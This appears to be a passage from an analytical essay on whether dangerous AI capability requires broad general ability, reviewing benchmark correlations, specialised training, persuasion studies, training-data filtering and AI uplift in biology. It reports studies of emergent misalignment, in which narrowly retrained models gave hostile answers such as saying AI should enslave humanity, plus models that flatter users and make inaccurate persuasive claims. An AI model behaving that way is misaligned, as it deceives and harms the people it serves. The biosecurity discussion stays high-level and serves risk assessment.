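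Krakauer also subtracts the general factor from the five scores and finds that seven of the ten correlations between the remainders are negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation hidden beneath general ability, but most of the negative correlation follows from the subtraction itself. His general factor weights the five tests almost equally, so each model's remainders must add up to roughly zero, and five quantities that add up to zero and vary equally have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. The pairs that remain positive are more interesting. Models that are unusually good at competition mathematics for their general level tend to be unusually good at advanced science too, and the same is true of school arithmetic and programming.

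The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The error range for Claude Fable 5, 159 to 166, overlaps almost entirely with the range for OpenAI's slightly older GPT-5.5 Pro, so the index cannot show which is better. It also cannot show whether either model is unusually strong in one dangerous field, because two models can have the same index even if one is better at biology and the other at hacking.

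### Whether hazardous knowledge comes with general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of analysis to find out which safety tests merely measure general ability. They studied 24 base models, which had only been pre-trained, and 22 chat models, which developers had trained further to follow instructions. They combined fourteen ability tests into a general score, which explained 72% of the variation among the base models and 71% among the chat models. They then compared this score with results on safety tests.

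One of these tests, WMDP, consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Its correlations with the general score ranged from −0.86 to −0.91. They are negative because Ren and colleagues count more hazardous knowledge as less safe. The more capable models nearly always knew more about all three subjects. On a test of exploiting software flaws, the correlation was only −0.31 for base models and −0.49 for chat models. Hazardous knowledge followed general ability much more closely than this practical skill did. These models are now more than two years old, and Ren and colleagues warn that such correlations depend on the choice of models and benchmarks.

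Models' propensities changed in a different way. When the researchers asked directly for help with cybercrime, more capable base models were more likely to give harmful responses (a correlation of −0.50), but among chat models there was almost no relationship (−0.07). More capable chat models sought power somewhat less in a set of text-based games, but they were more likely to flatter users. Developers can evidently change a model's propensities without removing its knowledge.

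These correlations can't show that nobody can build a model with dangerous knowledge and little else, because all the models in the samples learned in similar ways from similar text. Suppose that every developer used text that was 2% biology and 1% law. Those who trained on twice as much text would give their models twice as much of both, so biology and law scores would rise together even if knowing one subject didn't help with the other. A developer who used only biology text would break the pattern, but a sample without such developers wouldn't show this.

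Krakauer raises the same difficulty about the general factor as a whole. The factor could reflect shared training data or a shared mechanism, such as a way of reasoning that helps with every subject. If it reflects a shared mechanism, a model might need some general ability to get very good at anything hard. If it reflects shared data, breadth and depth go together only because developers supply them together. These studies leave out chess programs and AlphaFold, which have depth without breadth, because those systems can't take the exams. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to change a model's training data and measure which skills change.

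The correlations still give good reason to expect hazardous knowledge in general language models with high general scores, so evaluators can use these scores to decide which models to test first. The scores would not help evaluators find a specialised model, whose general score might be close to zero.

### Hanson's intersections and Patel's question

Knowing many fields would be more dangerous if it led to discoveries that specialists miss. For example, the cheap way to cause mass destruction that Nielsen fears might be found in an unexplored overlap between two fields.

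The economist Robin Hanson explains on his blog, Overcoming Bias, why such places should be common. He says most of his contributions came from applying what people know in one field to the problems of another. Someone who knows N fields can look for ideas in N(N − 1)/2 pairs of fields. That is 45 pairs for ten fields and 4,950 for a hundred, so a polymath who knows a hundred fields has 110 times as many pairs to search as someone who knows ten.

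Hanson thinks academics neglect the intersections between fields. People in one field often won't accept the expert version of another field's ideas if it differs from the popular version they already know. Academics who organise meetings on topics that join two fields usually invite the most prestigious people from each rather than specialists in the overlap. As a result, he argues, disciplines have long held beliefs that contradict each other. He suggests getting language models to examine pairs of distant fields, look for contradictions, replace them with more consistent views and repeat the process. He expects many obstacles, and says models may not yet reason well enough.

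The formula only counts pairs that could be searched, and most of the 4,950 may yield nothing useful. Searching each pair also takes effort, and one of Hanson's readers wished he had given an example or two. Still, if only one pair in a hundred were fruitful, there would be about fifty fruitful pairs.

In Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen quotes the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asking why models that have memorised almost all human knowledge hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person with such a memory would notice, for instance, that two separate findings about a symptom pointed to a cure. In 2023 Cowen had joked that the models had probably made such connections and we just hadn't asked them. By 2025 he was less sure, and Patel reported that nobody had given him a good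 answer.

Some people reply that models do have original insights, but too rarely for anyone to rely on them. If one suggestion in a thousand is both new and true, somebody has to check the other 999, so the obstacle is practical and might shrink as models improve or checking gets easier. Another explanation is limited memory. A scientist may think about a puzzle for months until an unrelated article suggests the answer, but a model that stores nothing between conversations has no earlier puzzle to connect the article to.

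Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, raised a more basic doubt in 2025. According to Slashdot, he wrote that AI was only filling in the blanks between existing facts. He thought real breakthroughs would require it to question its training data and ask unexpected questions. This is a serious objection to the idea that AI will soon produce scientific revolutions, but not to Hanson's proposal. Linking known facts from two separate fields is one way of filling in a blank, and the result can be valuable or dangerous without overturning existing knowledge.

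### Experiments and discoveries

In 2023 Dingli Yu, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues tested a simple kind of combination in experiments called Skill-Mix. They chose a topic at random, such as gardening, and several language skills, such as using a metaphor or a red herring. A model then had to write a few sentences on the topic that showed all the skills. With about a hundred topics, a hundred skills and five skills at a time, there are more than seven billion assignments, so very few can have appeared in the training text. GPT-4 could sometimes combine five skills, while most other models of the time struggled with more than two or three. The result is evidence against the view that models only repeat combinations they have seen. But the experiments covered only language skills, and combining those is very different from combining fields, such as using physics to solve a problem in medicine.

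The discovery claims of 2026 are far more ambitious. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. They include claimed solutions to the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. On average, each result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro.

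Mathematicians have not yet confirmed most of these results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that, the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. This check is strong evidence that a proof is valid, but it doesn't show that the result is new or important. If even a small fraction of the manuscripts turn out to be correct and new, language models will have made some discoveries.

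It is less clear whether the results show that the model combines fields. They come from algebra, number theory, logic, topology and several other branches, so the model has range as well as depth within mathematics. But a model could solve one problem in topology and another in logic without using either branch to help with the other. Stronger evidence would be a single proof that connects different areas, as when Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem through a link between elliptic curves and a seemingly unrelated class of functions. Mathematicians will have to read the new proofs to find out how many do this. A biologist may still see those proofs as depth in one field, because biologists tend to treat mathematics as a single subject.

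OpenAI's September claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, appears to be an example of depth. It took a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars' worth of computing. By contrast, a single agent responding to a single prompt produced nearly all of the October results, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports a more modest claim from Meta, that its Muse Spark model helped mathematicians write six papers that solved five open problems in areas such as probability and differential equations. Any link between fields in those papers could have come from the mathematicians.

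In OpenAI's October release, the model also started from problems that someone had given it, whereas Patel was asking about connections a model notices when nobody has told it where to look. The release fits Cowen's old joke better, since OpenAI asked roughly 4,000 times and got hundreds of answers it thought worth publishing. The release also weakens Hanson's worry that models can't reason well enough for his search, because a person or a simple program could list the 4,950 pairs and pose each as a question.

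Whether a model can notice a connection between fields unprompted, or only answer a question about it, matters less for misuse than for loss of control, because a malicious expert can supply the question. In either case, a person or the model must then test whether the idea works. A computer can check many mathematical proofs in minutes, but testing a new idea that combines two branches of biology usually requires an experiment. A model could therefore give an attacker a thousand such ideas, and the attacker would have no quick way to tell which were true.

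## Training experiments that add, widen or remove a skill

Researchers can learn more from training experiments than from benchmark correlations about whether depth in one field depends on breadth. If they train two copies of a model identically except for one change, any difference in ability probably comes from that change. They can give one copy extra practice at a single skill, or remove a subject from its training text, and then test what else is different.

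Training a large model is expensive, so most of the best-controlled experiments use small models or skills that are easy to score. When larger models are compared, they often differ in several ways at once, which makes the results harder to interpret.

### Specialists and generalists in programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. Contestants get six problems worth up to 100 points each and can submit up to 50 solutions per problem. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a system specialised for this contest with a later general model.

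OpenAI built the specialised system, o1-ioi, by giving o1, its first reasoning model, extra reinforcement learning on programming and a hand-designed search strategy. For each scored part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs, grouped those that behaved alike on test inputs, ranked the groups and submitted programs from the best ones. It scored 213 points out of 600 at the 2024 contest, near the middle of the human field. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general reasoning model, without the hand-designed strategy. With the same limit of 50 submissions, o3 scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360.

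OpenAI concluded that o3 had learned for itself much of what the engineers had built for o1-ioi, such as writing a slow but reliable program to check a faster one. But o3 also had more reinforcement learning and fresher training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generality. Specialising still produced a large gain over the starting model. On CodeForces, a website that hosts programming contests, the extra training raised o1's rating from 1673 to 1807, and the full search strategy raised it to 2214. The next general model, o3, reached 2724.

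Hand-built strategies remained useful for people without access to the best models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached the gold medal level on the 2025 IOI problems by combining a hand-built strategy with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download.

The strongest recent result for specialising comes from some of the same researchers at the chip company Nvidia. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, collected 22,000 contest problems and had a stronger general model write 1.2 million worked solutions. They trained a small model called Nano on these solutions, then added reinforcement learning. Its average score on the 2025 IOI problems, with one attempt at each, rose from 130 to 291. This was slightly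 above the score of Ultra, a general model from the same family that uses about eighteen times as many parameters at each step. Three general models from other developers still scored higher than Nano, including the one that wrote its training solutions.

Ficek and colleagues then specialised Ultra itself and ran it during the 2026 contest, under the same time limits and internet restrictions as the human contestants. It scored 535.4 points, while the best human scored 498.27. They believe no AI system had previously outscored the top contestant on a set of IOI problems. The run was unofficial and unsupervised. It used up to 760 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, so a small group could not easily repeat it.

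The result is a clear case of a specialised system exceeding the best people in its field, but it is weaker evidence that specialised systems beat general ones. The specialised Ultra was trained on solutions by GLM-5.2, a general model that outscored it when each had one attempt (66% against 59% of the available points on the 2025 problems). The experiment doesn't show how GLM-5.2 would have done in 2026 with the same search strategy and the same chips. All the tests were programming contests, so they don't show whether the specialised models became worse at anything else.

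### Specialists in science and medicine

The results are more mixed in science and medicine, where answers are often harder to check than a program is.

Some experiments favour specialised models. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) reports large gains in chemistry, physics and multilingual tasks after researchers gave a small general model extra training in each. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), by the training-data company DatologyAI, found that the timing of specialised training also matters. Developers usually add specialised text at the end, but DatologyAI mixed a small amount into pre-training from the start, repeating it 10 to 50 times. In fields whose texts differ greatly from ordinary web pages, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way did better than a standard model with three billion. It also forgot less of its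 general knowledge during later training.

In other experiments, extra training helped little or even did harm. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model that had extra medical training with its general counterpart. The medical model was worse on two tests of medical jargon and more overconfident about specialised terms. The extra training seems to have changed how much weight the model gave to knowledge it already had, without reorganising that knowledge.

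*MedMeta* (2026) tests whether models can draw overall conclusions from groups of medical studies. When the models had to rely on memory, AI judges preferred the conclusions of MedGemma, a medical model, to those of Gemma, its general-purpose counterpart. When both models could read source material, neither the AI judges nor human experts found a significant difference. The medical training apparently improved what MedGemma could recall much more than its ability to weigh evidence. If so, a specialised language model may be of little help to an expert who already has the relevant papers, and of more help to someone who doesn't know which papers to look for.

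Comparisons between whole groups of models are less reliable. In *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a very large general science model did far better than a much smaller specialised biology model on tests of biological sequences and structures, although both had learned from the same biological data. The difference in size might explain the gap. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested reasoning about images from experiments, and 24 general models averaged 37.3% while four science models averaged 25.0%. The paper notes that the two groups also differ in size and training.

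Extra training in a field often makes a model better at tasks in that field, but a stronger general model may still do them better. This favours the view that the most dangerous language model in a given field will usually be a frontier model. A specialist model matters more if its maker can't get a frontier model, if the frontier model refuses to help, or if ordinary text hardly covers the field.

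### Teaching a model to persuade

Persuasion is a useful test case because it looks like a single skill but probably needs broad knowledge. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of a model's persuasiveness comes from its size and how much from training aimed at persuasion. In the study, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

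The researchers trained models for persuasion in two ways. In one, the model learned to imitate about 9,000 especially persuasive conversations. In the other, they trained a separate reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. The chat model wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model picked one. The table shows how these methods and some other changes affected persuasion and accuracy.

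| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 | Higher, if later training is the same |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model added to open Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama models imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 for the newer GPT-4o |

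The researchers estimated that a model trained with a hundred times as much computing power as the leading models of the time would gain about 3.2 points. OpenAI had already produced a larger gain by training GPT-4o further, without making it bigger. Tailoring arguments to each person's views and background, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point.

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9. This made it at least as persuasive as the far larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models.

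That conclusion needs a qualification, because the reward model was a version of GPT-4o. The small model wrote the replies, but a much larger general model chose among them, so the whole system was neither small nor narrow. The method also selected the best of what the Llama model could already write rather than teaching it anything new. The attempt to teach it by imitation had no clear effect. Someone could perhaps train a small model to choose the replies, but this experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

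The gains in persuasion usually came with a loss of accuracy. The most persuasive combination the researchers identified had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Persuasiveness depended on the number of factual claims, and models that made more claims also got more of them wrong. Lying doesn't seem to have caused the gains, because when the researchers told one model to make up information, it said more false things but was no more persuasive.

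### AI against expert persuaders

A second project tested general models against skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The models included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, which had instructions but no extra training in persuasion. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

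AI changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did and by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. Forty-three debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They improved slightly, though chance could explain the gain, and AI still changed opinions by 4.1 points more than they did.

The coached debaters were as persuasive as the AI only when it had to write at a human pace and length. Normally the AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. The researchers infer that AI's advantage comes mainly from how much information it can deliver. The restriction also left the AI less room to explain its points, so the experiment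 doesn't prove that making fewer claims caused it to lose its advantage, although the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

In the last experiment, AI's advantage extended to a real, if small, decision about money. People could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

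When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the opinion experiments, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, and their political conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A campaign would have to get voters to talk to its chatbot for that long, perhaps repeatedly.

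Both projects suggest that a truly narrow system would persuade badly, because AI seems to persuade by producing dozens of relevant claims on whatever subject comes up. But the claims needn't all be true, and participants could hardly tell when they were false. A system with wide but shallow and unreliable knowledge might therefore persuade people quite well. Models had enough breadth for this well before they could do long projects by themselves.

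### Taking a subject out

Other researchers have tried to remove hazardous knowledge from a model and keep everything else. The simplest approach is to filter the training text so that the model never learns the subject.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a fairly small language model from scratch. One version learned from ordinary text, and for the others the researchers removed documents about biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. A quick search for suspicious terms cleared more than 90% of the documents. The strictest filter removed all the rest, including many that were probably harmless. A milder filter used a second program, in the last stage of training, to read the flagged documents and return some of them. The researchers replaced the removed text so that every version trained on the same amount.

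O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with WMDP, the multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge that Ren and colleagues also used. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP questions right, while random guessing should get 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a second format, in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. In this format the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering also lowered scores on the multiple-choice questions, though not as much as some methods that suppress knowledge in a finished model. Scores on 53 subjects outside biology, and on tests of common sense and reading, hardly changed.

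Anthropic ran a similar experiment that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a small language model to rate how harmful each pretraining document was, and removed those above a threshold. Filtering lowered the trained model's score on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing shrank by about a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The researchers found no significant drop in general knowledge, programming, prose, or harmless chemistry and biology.

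The Anthropic result is modest, partly because the unfiltered model had little knowledge of these subjects to begin with. The work also shows that deciding what to remove is hard. The filter that best recognised artificial examples of harmful text was too expensive to run on everything, so Chen and colleagues tried using it to check documents that the cheaper filter had flagged. Models trained on the data filtered this way had slightly more hazardous knowledge than models trained without any filter.

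According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI said it had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the training text for an open model it released in 2025. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, complained to Fortune that leading companies say very little about how they choose their training text, so outsiders can't tell how well filtering works in larger models. A larger model might infer some of the missing facts from related subjects.

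Removed knowledge can sometimes be restored, but O'Brien and colleagues found this much harder after filtering the training data than after trying to suppress knowledge in a finished model. Models trained on the filtered data lacked facts about the removed subject but could still understand and use them when a text provided them.

These experiments show that a model can be broad without knowing much about a particular dangerous subject. Someone who wanted to build a narrow but dangerous language model would need the reverse, a model that knows the dangerous subject without being broad, and the experiments don't show that this is possible.

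### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Extra training can also change a model's propensities in ways that the trainers didn't intend. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, Nature, 2026) describes the best-known example, "emergent misalignment", which the team first reported in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on code with security flaws. They expected it to write flawed code afterwards, and it did so more than 80% of the time. But according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper, it also gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions that had nothing to do with programming, while the original model never did. For example, the retrained model said that AI should enslave humanity.

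The broad effect did not appear in a variation of the experiment where the user in each training example explicitly asked for insecure code, as a referee noted in the paper's published *Peer Review File*. The code was just as flawed, so learning to write it can't have been enough to cause the change. A plausible explanation is that secretly giving someone flawed code is what a malicious assistant would do, and the training strengthened a general tendency to act like one. Giving flawed code to someone who asks for it, perhaps for a class on security, doesn't suggest malice. But Betley and colleagues say that many aspects of the effect remain unresolved.

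Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the bad behaviour caused by narrow training is broad but uneven, so a model may answer one question badly and another well. They tried different training schedules, but none clearly let a model learn the narrow task equally well without behaving badly elsewhere. They could partly predict which questions the model would answer badly from its internal activity before the narrow training, which suggests that the training draws on associations the model already has.

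Training a general model on a narrow task doesn't make the model narrow. Someone who trained a chatbot to do one harmful job might end up with a system that also deceived its own makers. A chess program could not change this way, because it has no knowledge of people or of malice for the training to draw on. However, the 20% figure comes from questions the researchers selected, and hostile answers in a conversation fall far short of a sustained attempt to gain power.

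### How far knowledge, skill and propensity come apart

Specific knowledge seems the easiest of the three to separate from the rest of a model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because only a small share of training documents contain precise scientific facts. When two other groups filtered out toxic and harmful text to improve models' behaviour, the models were sometimes worse at resisting attempts to provoke harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works poorly for propensities because a model can be rude or obey a harmful request without knowing any particular fact. A model might even need some examples of bad behaviour to recognise what to avoid. Only a handful of experiments on fairly small models support this hypothesis, but emergent misalignment also suggests that propensities are hard to confine to one subject.

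Developers can greatly improve one skill, as Nvidia did with programming, but how good the result is depends heavily on the general model they start with. Nvidia's large model, after one round of training on fewer examples, still did better than its small model did after three rounds plus reinforcement learning. A skill like persuasion also requires relevant knowledge to be useful.

None of these experiments tested whether a model can become highly skilled in one field without broad general capability. The specialised language models were general models with extra training, and even DatologyAI's method used specialised text for only a small part of pre-training. A system such as AlphaFold is better evidence on this question, because it learned from biological data instead of text on many subjects.

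## Specialised and general AI in biology

Biology is the usual example of a field where AI could be dangerous without being general. Transformer argues that a malicious expert could develop a new biological weapon using only a model with powerful biological abilities. This matches the earlier worked example of an expert with a specialised tool. Whether it is realistic depends on what specialised biological tools can do and how much work people must still do after a tool has produced its answer.

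### Design tools and language models

A biological design tool is an AI system that learns from biological data, such as the sequences and shapes of proteins, and helps scientists design new proteins or other biological material. Some related tools only make predictions, such as how a mutation will change a protein. A drug company might use both kinds to find a protein that sticks to a tumour. These tools typically output a sequence or a score, and the user has to know which tool suits the job, how to prepare the data and what the result means.

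A language model can explain the science to a beginner, suggest a plan and help work out why an experiment failed. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argued that language models would therefore mainly let more people use existing abilities, while design tools would mainly raise the "ceiling", meaning the worst harm that the most capable people could do.

| | Without language models | With language models |
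|---|---|---|
| Without design tools | Few people can cause large-scale harm | More people can use existing abilities |
| With design tools | The most capable people can do greater harm | More people can do greater harm |

The division was never strict. Sandbrink expected that design tools might also help less skilled people if the tools' designs became so reliable that nobody had to test them. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, regards lower barriers as the most immediate danger and thinks both language models and open biological tools are lowering them.

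Sandbrink's argument about language models draws on weapons programmes that failed. The lead scientist of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult in Nielsen's example, had a doctorate in virology, but he may have misunderstood a basic point about what he was trying to produce, and he couldn't get a laboratory method to work even with written instructions. A patient adviser might have helped with both problems. The Soviet and Iraqi programmes struggled to coordinate large teams in secret, so an AI that let a few people do the work of many would remove another obstacle.

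An AI adviser can't supply every kind of skill. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, gives the example of pipetting a small amount of liquid, which students sometimes attempt more than 50 times before it works. Sandbrink thought language models might do little for this sort of muscle memory. He expected them to help more with small adjustments that experts can describe but seldom publish, and with know-how that comes from combining several areas of expertise. A general model has a clear advantage in combining areas because a narrow tool can offer almost nothing there.

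With either kind of AI, an attacker still has to get materials and equipment, do the laboratory work, test whether the product behaves as predicted, make enough of it and deliver it, all without getting caught.

### From a candidate to a weapon

The best-known demonstration of danger from a narrow system comes from chemistry. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues reported that an AI tool for discovering drugs could also generate designs for plausible new toxic chemicals. A model that helps chemists avoid toxic molecules has to contain information about what makes molecules toxic, but it doesn't need any information about law, history or computer networks.

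But the tool only made predictions. A molecule predicted to be toxic may turn out to be harmless, too unstable to keep or impossible to make, and a chemist has to try making and testing it to find out. Anyone who can do that already has many of the skills a weapons project needs, and a new molecule helps them little unless it suits their purpose better than known poisons.

The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) points out that designing a biological agent that can spread is more complicated than designing a toxic molecule. How easily a disease spreads and how ill it makes people depend on many interacting parts of the organism and its host, and scientists lack the data to train a reliable model of these interactions. The report concluded that the AI tools available at the time could not design a new biological agent capable of causing an epidemic.

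Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation, used AI to design complete genomes, sixteen of which produced working viruses that infect bacteria. These viruses don't infect people, so the result is still far from a designed human epidemic, but it does show that AI can design a whole functioning virus, not just one of its parts. The article adds that a relatively lightweight model can do this kind of work if its biological data are good enough.

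There are also many tools to monitor. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Universities and companies often publish their design tools openly, as Sandbrink noted, and then cannot refuse a user.

Most tools are probably of little use to an attacker. RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated the misuse potential of 57 of the most advanced ones. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 in the "red" category of high concern and 15 in an "amber" category that calls for a closer look at each case. Several of the red tools could predict changes that might help a dangerous pathogen evade people's immunity. The ratings cover what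 a tool could contribute to a weapons project, but not the project's chance of success, which depends mostly on the people involved.

The claim that an expert could cause a biological disaster with a narrow tool has some support, but nobody has tested it directly. The evidence comes from what the tools can do on a computer and from a few laboratory results with harmless material. Experiments with people have mostly studied novices using language models.

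### Written tests

In 2024 RAND reported that the language models then available had not measurably changed the risk of a biological attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research on language models and specialised tools and concluded that neither posed an immediate risk, although it found the research immature and often speculative. These judgements concern models that are now several generations old.

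Language models have since overtaken experts on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, by the nonprofit SecureBio, has 322 questions about what to do when laboratory work goes wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) reports that leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while the latest models scored 55% to 61%. A co-author of the laboratory trial described below, writing for METR (2026), reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 already did better than 94% of the virologists on questions from their own specialities.

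The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes similar results from a government body's own tests. On open-ended biology questions, experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 38%, and the best models scored up to 60% higher. The best models did almost 90% better than experts at troubleshooting. In mid-2025 they also began to beat experts at answering questions a novice might ask about a photograph of an experiment.

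On the virology test, novices with access to language models scored 28%, slightly better than the experts but only about half what the models scored alone. Novices evidently don't get the full benefit of these models. They may ask the wrong question or prefer a wrong answer to a right one.

AI can help novices a great deal with written plans. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet (the likely range is 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probability, so if a hypothetical 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the AI group did.

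### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this advantage carries over to physical work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the usual classifiers that check for dangerous requests.

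For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them received safety training and four hours of instruction in using language models, but no instruction in laboratory techniques. The staff who judged their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

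Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks in the core sequence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain each of those differences too. The clearest difference was in keeping cells alive and growing, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Those with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap at this task was statistically significant.

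Because so few people completed the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also combined results from all the tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have made no difference or done slight harm, but they put the chance of some benefit at about 85%. When they divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

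The trial is therefore much better evidence against a huge effect than against a modest one. For the core sequence, the top of the estimated range was 2.35 times the success rate without AI. Since 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, even that increase would mean only about 15% of novices succeeding with AI.

The trial was also too small, given how hard the tasks turned out to be. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. At the success rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a commentary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, notes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result.

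The participants' work was easier than a real attacker's in some ways, because they didn't have to find a laboratory, buy materials, hide what they were doing or combine the separate tasks into one project. But the trial may also understate the danger, because an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and could use AI that is better than the models of mid-2025 or that connects to laboratory software. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. No later laboratory trial with the models of 2026 appears to have been published.

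### Why AI helped so little in the laboratory

If poor manual skill were the main obstacle, a more knowledgeable model would make little difference. Some of the trial's findings fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model or other resource, perhaps because videos can show techniques that text can only describe. During the trial, people with AI also lost some confidence in it, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

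But the models also often chose the wrong materials for a task that required analysing genetic sequences, though they did reasonably well at step-by-step instructions for growing cells. SecureBio and RAND researchers later reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, Homeland Security Newswire reports. The researchers concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. That finding is less reassuring about the future, because developers can correct wrong advice by improving the model, and models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025.

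How well people use the models could matter too. Four in ten participants with AI never uploaded a photograph to it. However, those who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in its internal studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The institute has not published those studies in the same detail, and neither finding establishes cause and effect. People may ask more questions because they are persistent or because they are stuck.

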